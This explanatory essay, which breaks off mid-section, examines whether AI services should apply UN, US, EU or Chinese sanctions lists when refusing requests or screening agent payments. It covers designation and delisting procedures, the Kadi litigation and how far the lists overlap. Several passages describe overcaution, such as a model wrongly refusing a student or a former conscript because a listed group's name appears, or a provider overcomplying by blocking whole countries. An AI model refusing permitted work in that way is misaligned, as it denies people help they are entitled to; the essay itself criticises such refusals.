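# Which sanctions lists should an AI's refusals follow: the United Nations' or those of single states?

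## What is a sanctions list, and how can an AI's refusal depend on one?

Sanctions are restrictions on dealings with a state, an organisation or a person, which governments impose to change the target's conduct or cut off its resources. A sanctions list is the official record of the people, companies, organisations and vessels under such restrictions, and placing a name on it is called designation. Some lists are multilateral, adopted by the United Nations Security Council and binding on all UN member states. Others are unilateral, adopted by a state or bloc without the Council's authority. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all keep unilateral lists. The best known is the US list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List), which now holds thousands of names and is maintained by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).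 In its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), OFAC dates its founding to December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War.

Banks have long checked their customers against sanctions lists, and companies that offer artificial intelligence now face the same lists. A chatbot answers questions, writes code and drafts documents for people who may be anywhere. An AI agent, which acts through other software, can also send a payment or place an order. Either can refuse a request because someone is on a sanctions list. Different authorities list different people, so somebody has to decide which authority's list the AI follows.

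### What follows from a designation

The usual consequence of being listed is an asset freeze. The Council of the EU's non-binding guide, *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024), divides this into the freezing of what a designated person owns and a prohibition on making funds and economic resources available to that person. Freezing is mostly a task for banks and others who hold the target's property. The prohibition applies to anybody who might pay, supply or give something to the target, so it matters more to a company that sells a service.

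The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002* (2002) defines "economic resources" as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that are not money but could be used to obtain money, goods or services. Under the EU guide's reading of that definition, a designated man may live in his own house and drive his own car, but he needs an authorisation to let the house or run the car as a taxi. Household gas, electricity, water and telephone lines fall outside the prohibition because he consumes them and cannot pass them on. It is not obvious how this applies to an AI's output, but a recipe is closer to the telephone line, while working commercial software is closer to the taxi because he could sell it.

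The Security Council uses the same design against Islamic State (ISIL), Al-Qaida and their associates. Resolution 2734 of June 2024, which the United States tabled as *United States of America: draft resolution* (UN Security Council, 2024), obliges every state to freeze the listed parties' property. Each state must also ensure that its nationals and the people on its territory make no funds or economic resources available, directly or indirectly, for those parties' benefit. The freeze covers resources used for Internet hosting and related services in support of a listed party, as well as the costs of a listed person's travel, including lodging. The resolution does not mention AI, but a paid account with an AI service looks much like a paid account with a web host, and an AI agent that booked a hotel room for a listed person at a friend's expense would fall under the rule on travel costs.

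This listing also brings a travel ban and an arms embargo. Under the travel ban, states must keep listed individuals from entering or crossing their territory, though no state has to turn away its own nationals. The arms embargo forbids supplying weapons, and it also forbids supplying "technical advice, assistance or training related to military activities". The second prohibition is the most relevant to an AI system that gives advice. The Council carried these measures over from resolutions of the early 2000s, so their drafters were very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind.

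American blocking is a broader ban. US persons generally may not engage in any transactions or dealings with a blocked person unless OFAC has exempted or licensed the dealings. Searching a list for a company's exact name can miss a blocked company, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any company at least half owned by blocked persons together, even if the company itself is on no list. Under the EU guide, control counts as well as ownership.

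### Embargoes, sectoral measures and export controls

Many restrictions do not depend on a listed name. A country embargo prohibits most dealings with a whole territory; OFAC gives Cuba and North Korea as examples. A government can also sanction another government as a whole, without naming every ministry and official. Sectoral measures restrict dealings with part of an economy, such as defence or finance. These are policy choices, and allies differ on them. *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), a comparison by OFAC and the British Treasury's sanctions office (OFSI), notes that OFSI has no broad country-wide sanctions.

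Many OFAC programmes are named after a country but restrict only listed persons connected with it. An AI provider that cut off everyone in such a country would refuse far more than the sanctions prohibit, which is known as overcompliance.

Not every listing freezes assets. OFAC keeps several non-SDN lists, whose entries trigger narrower prohibitions, for instance on trading a company's publicly traded securities. The US Entity List, an export-control list kept by the Department of Commerce, names parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods or technology without a licence. A company on that list alone keeps its bank accounts and can still buy anything the export rules don't restrict. An AI provider applying an asset freeze would look at who the customer is, while one applying an export control would also look at what the customer would receive.

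Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state threatens against foreigners who deal with those it has listed. Because of them, a company with no American staff or office may still consult the SDN List.

### The legal force of UN lists, and why the EU's own are unilateral

Security Council sanctions lists get their legal force from the Charter of the United Nations. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, Article 41 lets it choose measures short of armed force and call on members to apply them. These measures can include cutting economic relations and postal, telegraphic, radio and "other means of communication". Under Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. If a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter prevails under Article 103. A government therefore cannot cite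 a trade treaty as a reason not to freeze a listed group's money.

A state must obey the measure even if it did not vote for it. Russia abstained on resolution 2734 while the other fourteen Security Council members voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024), but Russia still has to apply the resolution.

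These articles bind states, which then bind companies through their own law. The EU, for example, automatically writes UN sanctions into EU law, as its diplomatic service, the EEAS, explains in *The adoption of EU sanctions*. The UN list therefore applies to an AI developer in Paris through an EU regulation. Choosing the UN's list over those of single states determines whose names to act on, but national authorities enforce the sanctions either way.

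The EU's own listings are harder to classify. The Council of the EU's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions* explains that the Council adopts them by unanimity, so 27 governments have agreed to each one, more than sit on the Security Council. They are still not multilateral in the sense that matters here, because the 27 act under a treaty among themselves and their sanctions apply within EU jurisdiction. Brazil and India never undertook to carry out EU decisions, and Article 25 of the Charter does not oblige them to. The Council of the EU's *Types of sanctions the EU adopts* likewise distinguishes UN sanctions, "mixed" regimes in which the EU adds stricter measures to the UN's, and "autonomous" sanctions that the EU imposes on its own initiative. In a mixed regime, the EU's additions are unilateral, even though the UN measures they supplement bind the whole world.

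### Where a list can act on an AI service

A provider can apply a list at four layers of its service, and it knows different things at each.

When screening accounts, the provider compares a customer's name, payment details and location with the list. OFAC calls software screening of customers and transactions the most common internal control, and also suggests location checks. The provider has real identifying data at this stage, but matching is imperfect. The EU guide warns that a name alone can fit many people, and says authorities should publish dates of birth, passport numbers and other identifiers with each designation.

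In its terms of use, the provider can require customers to declare that they are not on a given list and do not act for anyone who is. A dishonest customer will sign anyway, but the clause gives the provider grounds to close the account later. Screening and terms of use both produce access restrictions, which means the provider declines to serve someone at all, whatever that person wants to ask.

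The model's trained behaviour is a different layer, where the model itself declines a request within a conversation (a model refusal). The model usually sees only what the user types and can seldom check who the user is. OFAC updates its lists frequently, while a model's built-in knowledge is fixed by training, so a model relying on that knowledge would apply an outdated list. A developer could give it a search tool for current entries, but it would still lack the user's passport number to check against them. The model can judge the request itself. A conduct-based refusal depends on what someone asks for and the harm it could do, not on who is listed.

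The last layer, which matters for agents, is a separate check that can compare the recipient with a list before an agent pays an invoice or makes a tool call (an instruction to another program). The check has a named payee and an amount to work with, much as a bank does. If it raises an alert, OFAC distinguishes three outcomes: block the property, reject the transaction, or proceed. A US company that holds a blocked person's money must freeze it and report to OFAC within ten business days, so an agent that merely returned the money would leave its operator in breach.

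### Requests by, for and about a listed party

A request can be made *by* a listed party or someone acting for it. It can be *for* that party, meaning that the result would benefit it, whoever is asking. Or it can be only *about* the party. Sanctions law has settled wording for the first two cases. The British prohibition covers resources made available "to, or for the benefit of" a designated person, and CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, the Caribbean edition of a world standard against terrorist financing, uses nearly the same phrase. Asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes do not prohibit discussing a listed party.

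Suppose the Security Council has put a militia on its ISIL and Al-Qaida list. The militia controls a valley with one town in it.

An engineer who maintains a listed militia's drones asks a chatbot why a motor fails when the aircraft carries a heavier load. The militia is making the request through a man who works for it, and a good answer would be technical advice on a military activity, so the arms embargo points towards refusal. Whether the law treats an automated answer as something the developer has "supplied" is a separate question, but the purpose of the clause is clear enough. That evening the same man asks how to bring down his daughter's fever. The answer is neither a weapon nor military advice, and it gives him nothing he could sell, so nothing in the purpose of the UN measures calls for refusing him.

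A charity tells its bill-paying agent to send the town's clinic money for medicine and fuel. Neither the charity nor the clinic is listed, but the clinic buys its electricity from the militia, so part of the money may indirectly benefit a listed party, which the freeze forbids. However, the *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC), explains that a resolution of December 2022 obliges states to permit certain humanitarian payments, goods and services despite UN asset freezes. This exemption covers the processing of payments and, besides the delivery of aid, "other activities that support basic human needs", as quoted in *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024). The Security Council kept it in force for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council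 Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024). If the exemption covers the charity, the agent can pay.

A student at a foreign university asks for help writing a history of the militia that covers its founding, its split from a larger movement, and how it taxes farmers. Although the militia is listed, the request transfers nothing to it, so the designation gives no reason to refuse. If the student asks for the exact recipe for the militia's roadside bombs, the model should decline, but it should do the same for a group that nobody has listed.

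The four layers treat these people quite differently:

| Layer | Engineer, drone fault | Charity, payment to the clinic | Student, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account screening | Finds him only if the account data show his employer, since his own name is on no list | No match on the charity | No match |
| Terms of use | He breaks a clause against acting for listed parties | No breach, unless the terms exclude the whole territory | No breach |
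| Trained behaviour | The model can recognise the military purpose and refuse | The model can help with the paperwork | The model can answer; one that reacts to the militia's name alone would refuse wrongly |
| Payment and tool checks | Nothing to check, as the answer is text | May raise an alert over the location or the payee; someone must then apply the exemption | Nothing to check, unless an agent buys documents from the militia |

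Name screening relies most on the list, but it may well miss the one request that the listing gives good reason to refuse. The payment check may stop the one request that the Security Council took care to protect. The student could go from asking *about* the militia to doing something *for* it in a single step, by telling an agent to buy the militia's pamphlets from its website.

If only the United States had listed the militia, neither the UN arms embargo nor the UN's humanitarian exemption would apply to it. An American provider would have to check OFAC's rules and licences before its agent paid the clinic. A provider elsewhere might have no duty to stop the payment, unless American jurisdiction reached it in some other way. The payment therefore depends on whose list the provider follows. The drone question would be just as dangerous and the student's chapter just as harmless, so a model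 could decide those two requests from their content alone. The question for an AI's refusals is therefore whose list should count, at which layer of the service, and for which requests.

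## How does a name get onto and off each list?

How much weight an AI developer should give a listing depends partly on who proposed the name, on what evidence, who had to agree, and whether anyone outside the authority could check the decision. The United Nations, the EU, the United States and China differ on all of these points.

### Listing by a Security Council committee

Each UN sanctions regime has a committee made up of all fifteen Security Council members. A name usually comes from a member state, which submits a "statement of case" explaining why the person or organisation meets the criteria, with whatever supporting evidence the state is willing to share. For the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, the criterion is association with either group, for example by financing, arming or recruiting for it. The committee's guidelines do not require a criminal charge or conviction, because the Council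 treats the sanctions as preventive. The Financial Action Task Force, whose standard is reproduced in CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, tells states to work on "reasonable grounds" or a "reasonable basis", which is closer to what police need for an arrest than to what a court needs for a conviction.

The committee decides by consensus, normally in writing. The chair circulates the proposal, and the name goes on the list unless one of the fifteen members objects before the deadline. The person concerned gets no hearing. The committee publishes a "narrative summary" of its reasons, but the governments that hold the evidence keep it.

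In the first years after 2001, a person on the list could not ask the committee to remove them. They had to persuade their own government, or the government of the country where they lived, to ask for them, and then every committee member had to agree. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went to the European courts instead.

### The Kadi litigation

The US Treasury listed Kadi as a supporter of terrorism on 12 October 2001. The UN committee followed on 17 October, and two days later the European Community added him to its own regulation and froze his assets there. No court had convicted him of anything connected with terrorism.

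He lost his first case in 2005. The EU's Court of First Instance reasoned that the regulation merely carried out a Security Council decision, which had priority over other treaties under the UN Charter, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council. The court would check the decision only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and it found no breach.

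The Court of Justice reversed this on 3 September 2008, in *Kadi and Al Barakaat*. It held that every EU regulation must respect fundamental rights, including one that implements a UN resolution. An international agreement could not change that, because the EU's founding treaties rank above it in EU law. The judges said they were reviewing only the EU regulation, and they did not challenge the resolution's standing in international law.

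The Court then found that Kadi could not defend himself because the EU institutions had never told him the evidence against him. Without that evidence, the Court could not review the listing either, which deprived him of effective judicial protection. Freezing his property for years without giving him a chance to put his case also unjustifiably restricted his right to property. The Court accepted that the authority should not warn a target beforehand, since he could move his money, but held that it had to give its reasons when it listed him or soon afterwards. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the institutions could fix the procedure.

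The European Commission had only the UN committee's summary of reasons to go on. It sent the summary to Kadi, considered his comments and relisted him in November 2008. Kadi sued again, and the General Court annulled the new listing in 2010. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013.

The 2013 judgment set out the test that EU courts still use. The authority must disclose its reasons and answer the person's comments. If the person challenges the listing, the court checks whether it rests on a "sufficiently solid factual basis", meaning that at least one of the stated reasons is specific and supported by evidence. The authority bears the burden of proof. It may show secret evidence to the court alone, and if it declines to produce any evidence, the court decides on what it has.

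The Court applied the test to Kadi and found little substance in the summary. It found the allegation that companies he owned in Albania had channelled money to extremists too vague to answer, because it did not identify the companies, the extremists or the dates. The allegation that people might have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares was specific enough, but Kadi denied it in detail and the EU institutions produced nothing to support it. The Court concluded that the UN listing gave European judges nothing to justify freezing his assets, though it did not find him innocent.

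### The Ombudsperson for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list

The UN had changed its procedure by the time of that last judgment. The Council created an Ombudsperson in resolution 1904 of December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi ruling, and strengthened the office in resolution 1989 of 2011. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) describes how states negotiated both resolutions and why "a court was never in the cards".

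The Ombudsperson asks states for information, conducts research, interviews the petitioner and writes a "comprehensive report" that recommends keeping or removing the name. If the report recommends removal, the name comes off after a fixed period unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or a member has the matter sent to the Council. A single state therefore cannot keep a name on the list merely by objecting in committee, as it can under the usual consensus rule. The Insurance Commission of The Bahamas says the same rule applies when the state that originally proposed the name asks to remove it. A request from any other state still needs every member's agreement.

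The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) describes the delisting of Yassine Chekkouri, which took fourteen months. His petition reached the committee on 23 June 2023. States had six months to supply information. The Ombudsperson submitted his report in April 2024 and presented it in June, and the committee delisted Chekkouri on 23 August. Chekkouri received a redacted copy of the report in September. Petitioners had previously received only a summary, but a Security Council resolution that year gave them the right to the redacted report.

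The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today, not whether the original listing was justified. He may still conclude that the material never showed a link to either group. His office does not find this surprising, since the listed person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". A national court's conviction or acquittal does not bind him, because the court may have answered a different question under a different standard.

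By 28 March 2025, the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole process, according to the latest totals in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). It granted 72, which removed 67 individuals and 28 entities, and rejected 33. At least one more name came off through the Ombudsperson in June 2025, according to a UN press release in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

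People with a good case are more likely to petition, so the 69 per cent success rate does not mean that most names on the list are mistakes. Some petitioners may also succeed because they have left the group since they were listed. But only 112 petitions had been accepted for review in about fifteen years, and the Ombudsperson suspects that many listed people have never heard of his office. The list may therefore contain other names that would not survive a review.

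The Ombudsperson's powers are also limited. He depends on governments for evidence, and in the two cases his office completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply. Designating states' answers ranged from a bare statement of position to detailed information. In another case, a lack of UN funds delayed his interview with a petitioner. Richard Malanjum, who held the post, complained repeatedly that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, and in March 2025 he resigned, effective 1 October. Nobody can appeal against the result, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, but a rejected petitioner may apply again with new information.

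### The Focal Point for every other UN list

People on the other UN lists, such as those for North Korea, Libya and Somalia, cannot use the Ombudsperson. Since 2006 they have had a Focal Point, which was originally a desk in the Secretariat that passed requests to the governments concerned. It had no mandate to judge the merits of a request. According to the United Nations (2024), the desk had received 24 requests about the Iraq list and 25 about the Al-Qaida and Taliban list by 5 March 2024.

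The European Court of Human Rights also found this arrangement inadequate in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), which concerned an Iraqi on the UN's Iraq list whose assets Switzerland intended to confiscate. The court held that the Swiss courts should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary.

In July 2024 the Council unanimously replaced the desk with an appointed official (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting*, 2024). The new Focal Point questions states, communicates with the petitioner and presents a comprehensive report to the committee. In *Sanctions* (2024), Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, calls the Focal Point's report the most substantive change to the mandate.

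The Focal Point remains the weaker office. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024) lists its new functions, including gathering information and correcting cases of mistaken identity. They do not include the power to make a recommendation that takes effect unless all fifteen members reject it. The Advisory Committee counted 414 individuals and 104 entities on the lists the Focal Point handles, and advised giving the office two staff posts instead of the three proposed.

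### The EU's own listings

An autonomous EU sanctions listing starts with a proposal from a member state or the High Representative, who heads the EU's foreign policy. Working groups of national diplomats examine the evidence, which often consists of press articles and company records because these can be shown in court. The Council of the EU then decides unanimously and publishes a statement of reasons for each name in the *Official Journal*. The listed person can ask the Council to reconsider the listing and can also challenge it before the General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice. The 2013 Kadi test also applies to these listings.

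The EU's General Court has annulled some of the Council's sanctions listings. In March 2023 it annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, whose son ran the Wagner mercenary group, because the Council had shown little more than the family tie. In April 2024 it annulled the first listings of two Russian bankers, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, finding that the Council had not proved that they supported the war or those responsible for it.

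The bankers still remained under sanctions, because the judgment covered only the period up to March 2023 and the Council had since renewed their listings under later acts, which they had to challenge separately. An annulment is therefore a ruling on one decision and its evidence, and the name may stay on the list throughout. The EU courts' annual statistics include the number of sanctions cases but not how many ended in annulment, so there is no official success rate to compare with the Ombudsperson's.

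A name can also come off through bargaining. EU listings expire unless the Council renews them, and those concerning Russia's war in Ukraine must be renewed every six months. Renewal must be unanimous, so one government can threaten to let the whole list lapse. In March 2025 the EU dropped four people from its Russia list after Hungary made such a threat, according to press reports. No court had ruled that the four should be removed.

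### OFAC's designations

Most American listings begin with the President. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), he declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and issues an executive order that sets criteria for blocking people's property. The order may name the first targets, and it authorises the Treasury to add others, usually after consulting the State Department.

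OFAC's investigators compile the evidence the agency relies on into a file called the administrative record, and other departments comment on it. No judge approves the designation, and the target gets no warning. OFAC normally announces the name with a press release that outlines the reasons, but the record may include classified material.

OFAC's criteria are either "conduct-based", such as taking part in certain behaviour, or "status-based", such as holding a government post or being a close relative of a blocked person. Many programmes also cover people who gave a blocked person "material support" or acted on that person's behalf. The EU judges found that Prigozhina's family tie was not enough to list her, but it could be enough under an American programme whose criteria include relatives.

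A listed person can petition OFAC to reconsider. OFAC, which made the listing, also decides the petition. It may delist him if his behaviour has changed, the basis for the sanction no longer exists, or he has died.

He can also sue, but American judges defer to OFAC. They ask whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked support in OFAC's record, rather than deciding for themselves whether the allegations are true. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a federal appeals court allowed OFAC to rely on intelligence data and hearsay. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

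Kadi tried this route too. In March 2012 a federal court in Washington upheld his US designation. The EU's General Court had annulled the European one eighteen months earlier, and the UN committee delisted him seven months later. The courts applied different tests, and the American judge also had OFAC's record, which the European courts never saw. OFAC removed Kadi in November 2014, so for two years he was on the SDN List but no longer on the UN's.

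Challengers do better when they dispute what the statute covers. OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a set of programs that conceal the origin of cryptocurrency payments, because North Korean hackers used it. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court did not doubt that the hackers used it, but held that software that nobody owns or can alter is not "property" that IEEPA allows OFAC to block. OFAC delisted Tornado Cash in March 2025.

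### China's countermeasures and Unreliable Entity List

China has two main procedures. One, under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, lets departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, list people and organisations that take part, directly or indirectly, in making or carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China. The departments may also list the target's spouse and close relatives, a company's senior managers, and other organisations those people run. The law sets no standard of evidence. The foreign ministry or another department announces the names, often with a sentence or two of explanation. Article 7 makes these decisions final, so they can't be appealed in court.

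Implementing rules of March 2025 added a way to ask for relief. A listed party that has corrected its conduct and dealt with the consequences may apply to the department that imposed the measures to have them suspended, changed or cancelled. The rules don't clearly provide for a company that thinks it did nothing wrong.

China's commerce ministry runs the Unreliable Entity List, created in 2020, with other departments. The list covers foreign companies that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that break off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminate against them. The authorities can investigate a company and hear its defence, but they may list a company without an investigation when they consider the facts clear. In September 2024 the ministry opened an investigation of PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, over an alleged boycott of cotton from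 Xinjiang. PVH had thirty days to respond. The ministry published a preliminary finding against it in January 2025 and listed it in February.

The authorities have used this list much more since, making 67 designations in 2025 against three in 2024, according to a commentary by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq. A 2026 decree added a Malicious Entity List for those who help carry out foreign measures that China has declared improper. Jones Day found the new list's criteria broad enough to leave officials wide discretion.

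Removal can follow diplomacy. In May 2025, after trade talks with Washington, China's commerce ministry suspended for 90 days its measures against 17 American companies it had added to its Unreliable Entity List the month before. The companies did not have to show that they had changed anything.

### What a listing proves

None of the four procedures requires proof at the criminal standard. Most entries on any list have never been through an outside review, and an entry that has survived one carries more weight.

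| List | What an entry shows if nobody has challenged it | What surviving a challenge adds |
|---|---|---|
| UN, ISIL and Al-Qaida | A state alleged a link and no committee member objected | An independent official found a reasonable and credible basis for the listing |
| UN, other lists | Governments on the committee accepted the case for listing | The committee kept the name; since 2024 it has a report from the Focal Point |
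| EU | 27 governments accepted a published statement of reasons | A court found evidence for at least one of the reasons |
| US (SDN List) | OFAC concluded that the target meets the criteria | A judge found that OFAC's record could support this conclusion |
| China | Officials decided that the target had acted against China's interests | Little, as the department that made the decision usually reviews it |

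An unchallenged UN terrorism listing is best read as a suspicion that fifteen governments were willing to act on. Review by the Ombudsperson brings it closer to a finding. But the UN keeps a petitioner's name confidential if the petition fails, so a developer reading the list cannot tell which entries were kept after the 33 rejected requests and which nobody has examined since the committee made them. EU judgments are public, so anyone can look up whether a court has upheld a particular listing.

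When an American agency designates someone for their conduct, it makes a finding based on evidence that the public mostly cannot see. OFAC can also list someone for their status, such as being a minister, and that fact may be beyond dispute. The EU has a similar criterion for leading businesspeople in Russia. A status-based entry can be accurate even if the person did nothing wrong.

Chinese listings are mainly policy decisions, and the facts behind them are often uncontested. When China lists an American manufacturer for selling arms to Taiwan, the company does not deny the sale. The dispute is over whether the sale was wrong, and reviewing the evidence would not settle that.

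Policy goals also affect who is on the UN's list. In resolution 2799 of 2025, the Security Council removed Syria's transitional President and his interior minister from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, reports that delegates welcomed the decision as a help to Syria's economic recovery. The President had once led Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and the Council could delist him without finding that he had not.

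## Where do the lists agree and disagree?

The UN's list is short and the American one is very long. Two websites that combine published sanctions lists, OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* and Sanctions Checklist's *Data Sources*, gave these totals in November 2026:

| List | OpenSanctions, 15 November | Sanctions Checklist, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 1,401 | 1,007 |
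| US (SDN List) | 38,455 | 19,629 |
| EU | 8,299 | 6,303 |
| UK | 7,145 | 6,458 |
| China | 444 | 259 (on 3 August) |

By either count, the SDN List is at least 19 times as long as the UN's. The two sites' counts seem to differ mainly because OpenSanctions gives addresses, securities and cryptocurrency wallets separate records, so a company with two addresses can take up three records. Across 96 sources, OpenSanctions holds 310,101 records but only 73,920 sanctioned targets.

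The Chinese figures are the least certain. The total of 259 includes 66 names on the Unreliable Entity List, 153 on an export-control list and 40 on an export-control watch list. It leaves out the foreign ministry's countermeasures, which are the closest Chinese equivalent to an SDN listing.

Aliases distort totals too. One entry in the UN Security Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions 14.08.2026* (2026) gives a Qatari man six "good quality" alternative spellings of his name, so a program that counted names would count him at least seven times. An authority that lists every company in a group also has a longer list than one that names only the parent, even if both block the same companies through an ownership rule.

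The number of names on the UN's sanctions lists has barely changed in years. Niederberger and Biersteker (2022), in *UN Individual Sanctions Listing and Delisting Patterns*, counted 970 active names in December 2021, 714 of them individuals. By contrast, the number of active listings on the US SDN list grew about thirteenfold between the 2000s and the 2020s, according to *The Coordination Gap*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

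### How much the lists overlap

Nearly every national list starts from the UN's. The UK, Australia and the EU copy UN names into their own lists, while the United States spreads them over several of its programmes. Canada makes the UN lists binding without copying them, so comparing only published lists would make Canada appear to ignore many UN names.

Beyond that shared core, someone has to decide whether two entries describe the same person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) describes how analysts do this by hand, comparing pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) automatically linked entries on the British and EU lists of 4 November 2026 if they shared a name and a date of birth. He included only people with a recorded date of birth and a name in Latin script, which left 3,330 British and 3,773 EU entries. These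 7,103 entries came down to 5,296 people, which implies that roughly 1,800 people, or about half of each group, were on both lists.

The true overlap is probably higher, because a rule like this misses people whose names the two authorities spell differently. When Huyut rewrote listed Arabic names as a Turkish bank would spell them, even software that tolerates small spelling differences found only 69 per cent of the people.

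Most other measurements concern Russia, where the United States, the EU and the UK have pursued the same goal since 2022. In late 2022 the EU had listed 1,386 individuals over the war, the UK 1,463 and the United States 1,331, according to Jenkins, a reporter for an association of sanctions specialists. Similar totals do not show that the lists contain the same names. When CSIS compared the names, it found that the EU or the UK had matched less than half of those in the American Russia programme, including 74 per cent of the more than 1,900 individuals but only 31 per cent of the more than 4,300 companies and other entities.

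The degree of overlap also depends on which list the comparison starts from. If every entry on a short list also appears on a long one, the short list is fully matched, but only a small share of the long list is. CSIS found that the United States matches between 40 and 80 per cent of current EU and British designations, a higher share than the reverse. Much of the gap therefore comes from the large number of American listings, but not all of it, because Britain and the EU also list many targets that the United States does not.

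The overlap between sanctions lists can change quickly. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, counted the Russian-controlled oil tankers on the American, EU and British lists. In January 2025 only 17 were on all three. By 31 July 122 were, because the EU and the UK had added hundreds of ships while the United States had added none since 10 January. Another 247 were on the EU and British lists only, and 77 on the American list only. By their figures, 575 tankers were on at least one list in July, and about a fifth of those were on all three. An AI agent arranging freight would have had to reject 216 of these ships if it followed the American list and 444 if it followed the EU's.

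The lists agree much less where policies differ. About 65 per cent of American designations related to Myanmar also appear on an EU or British list, but less than 1 per cent of those related to Cuba do.

Commercial interests may explain some of the gaps. In *Asymmetric sanctions on Russian individuals*, Djankov looked at the 50 Russians who were richest before the invasion. By March 2025, the United States had listed eight of them whom the EU had not, and the EU had listed two whom the United States had not. Several of the eight ran companies that supplied Europe with nickel, aluminium or fertiliser. One of the two was the majority owner of a company with 16 per cent of the American fertiliser market. Djankov's explanation is plausible but unproven, because the cases are few and he does not compare them with the Russians whom the EU did list, many of whom may also have had large European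 businesses.

### Nine parties on four lists

The table below compares the lists on nine parties, because a developer can't tell from overlap rates what would happen to a particular customer or payee. It gives the year of a listing where that helps. The Chinese column includes parties listed by the UN, since UN listings also bind China.

| Party | UN | US (SDN List) | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
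| Al-Qaida | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the UN | Yes, from the UN |
| KOMID, North Korea's main arms exporter | Yes (2009) | Yes (2005) | Yes, from the UN | Yes, from the UN |
| East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a Uyghur militant group | Yes (2002) | Yes (2002) | Yes, from the UN | Yes, from the UN and on its own account |
| Hamas | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hezbollah | No | Yes, all of it | Military wing only (2013) | No |
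| Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Not as a whole; the force of UN listings of their companies and commanders is in dispute | Yes | Yes (2010; terrorist list 2026) | No |
| CEDINIQ, a Cuban state nickel research centre | No | Yes (September 2026) | No | No |
| A judge of the International Criminal Court | No | Yes (June 2025) | No | No |
| Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker | No | No | No | Yes (2023), a ban on trade and new investment |

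A provider that refused to serve or pay anyone on its chosen list, but still answered questions about them, would refuse Al-Qaida, KOMID and ETIM under any of the four lists. The UN committee was still amending its ISIL and Al-Qaida list on 4 September 2026, according to a UN Security Council press statement (2026).

In 2020 the US State Department removed ETIM from its Terrorist Exclusion List, which concerns immigration, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. That decision did not revoke the 2002 asset freeze, which is a separate measure.

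An agent following the American or EU list would refuse to serve Hamas, but one following the UN's or China's could let it open an account. The EU lists only Hezbollah's military wing, a distinction that is hard to apply because Hezbollah also runs clinics and schools and holds seats in Lebanon's parliament, and its leaders have denied that the military wing is separate. An agent following the American SDN List would refuse to pay a Hezbollah clinic, while one following the EU list would have to judge whether the money could reach the fighters.

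The Revolutionary Guards are a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, and many Iranian men have done their compulsory service in them. A provider following the American or EU list would refuse to serve the organisation and the companies it owns. A former conscript is not listed merely because he served, but a model that reacted to the words "Revolutionary Guards" in his CV might refuse to help him anyway.

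Only a provider following the American list would have to refuse CEDINIQ, which OFAC's *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designations; Belarus-related Designations Removals* (2026) lists as added on 17 September. The same is true of the judge. REDRESS's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions Mid-Year Update* (2025) reports that the United States designated four judges, including this one, and the Court's prosecutor in the first half of 2025. Only a provider following China's lists would have any reason to refuse Lockheed Martin. The Chinese measure bars the company from trading with China and investing there, so a provider that treated it as an asset freeze would be overcomplying.

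The UN list therefore shuts out three of the nine, and the SDN List shuts out eight. The EU list shuts out five and part of Hezbollah, and China's list shuts out four.

A "yes" in the table can also stand for different restrictions. In 2021 the UN imposed only a travel ban on the people it had listed over Guinea-Bissau, while the EU also froze their assets. Licences add exceptions. OFAC's *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation; Issuance of New and Amended General Licenses* (2026), a notice of 15 October, allows certain transactions with Lukoil petrol stations outside Russia even though the Russian oil company is on the SDN List.

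### Ignored, out of step or protected

Two lists can differ on a party for three reasons, and each has different consequences for a provider that refuses the party.

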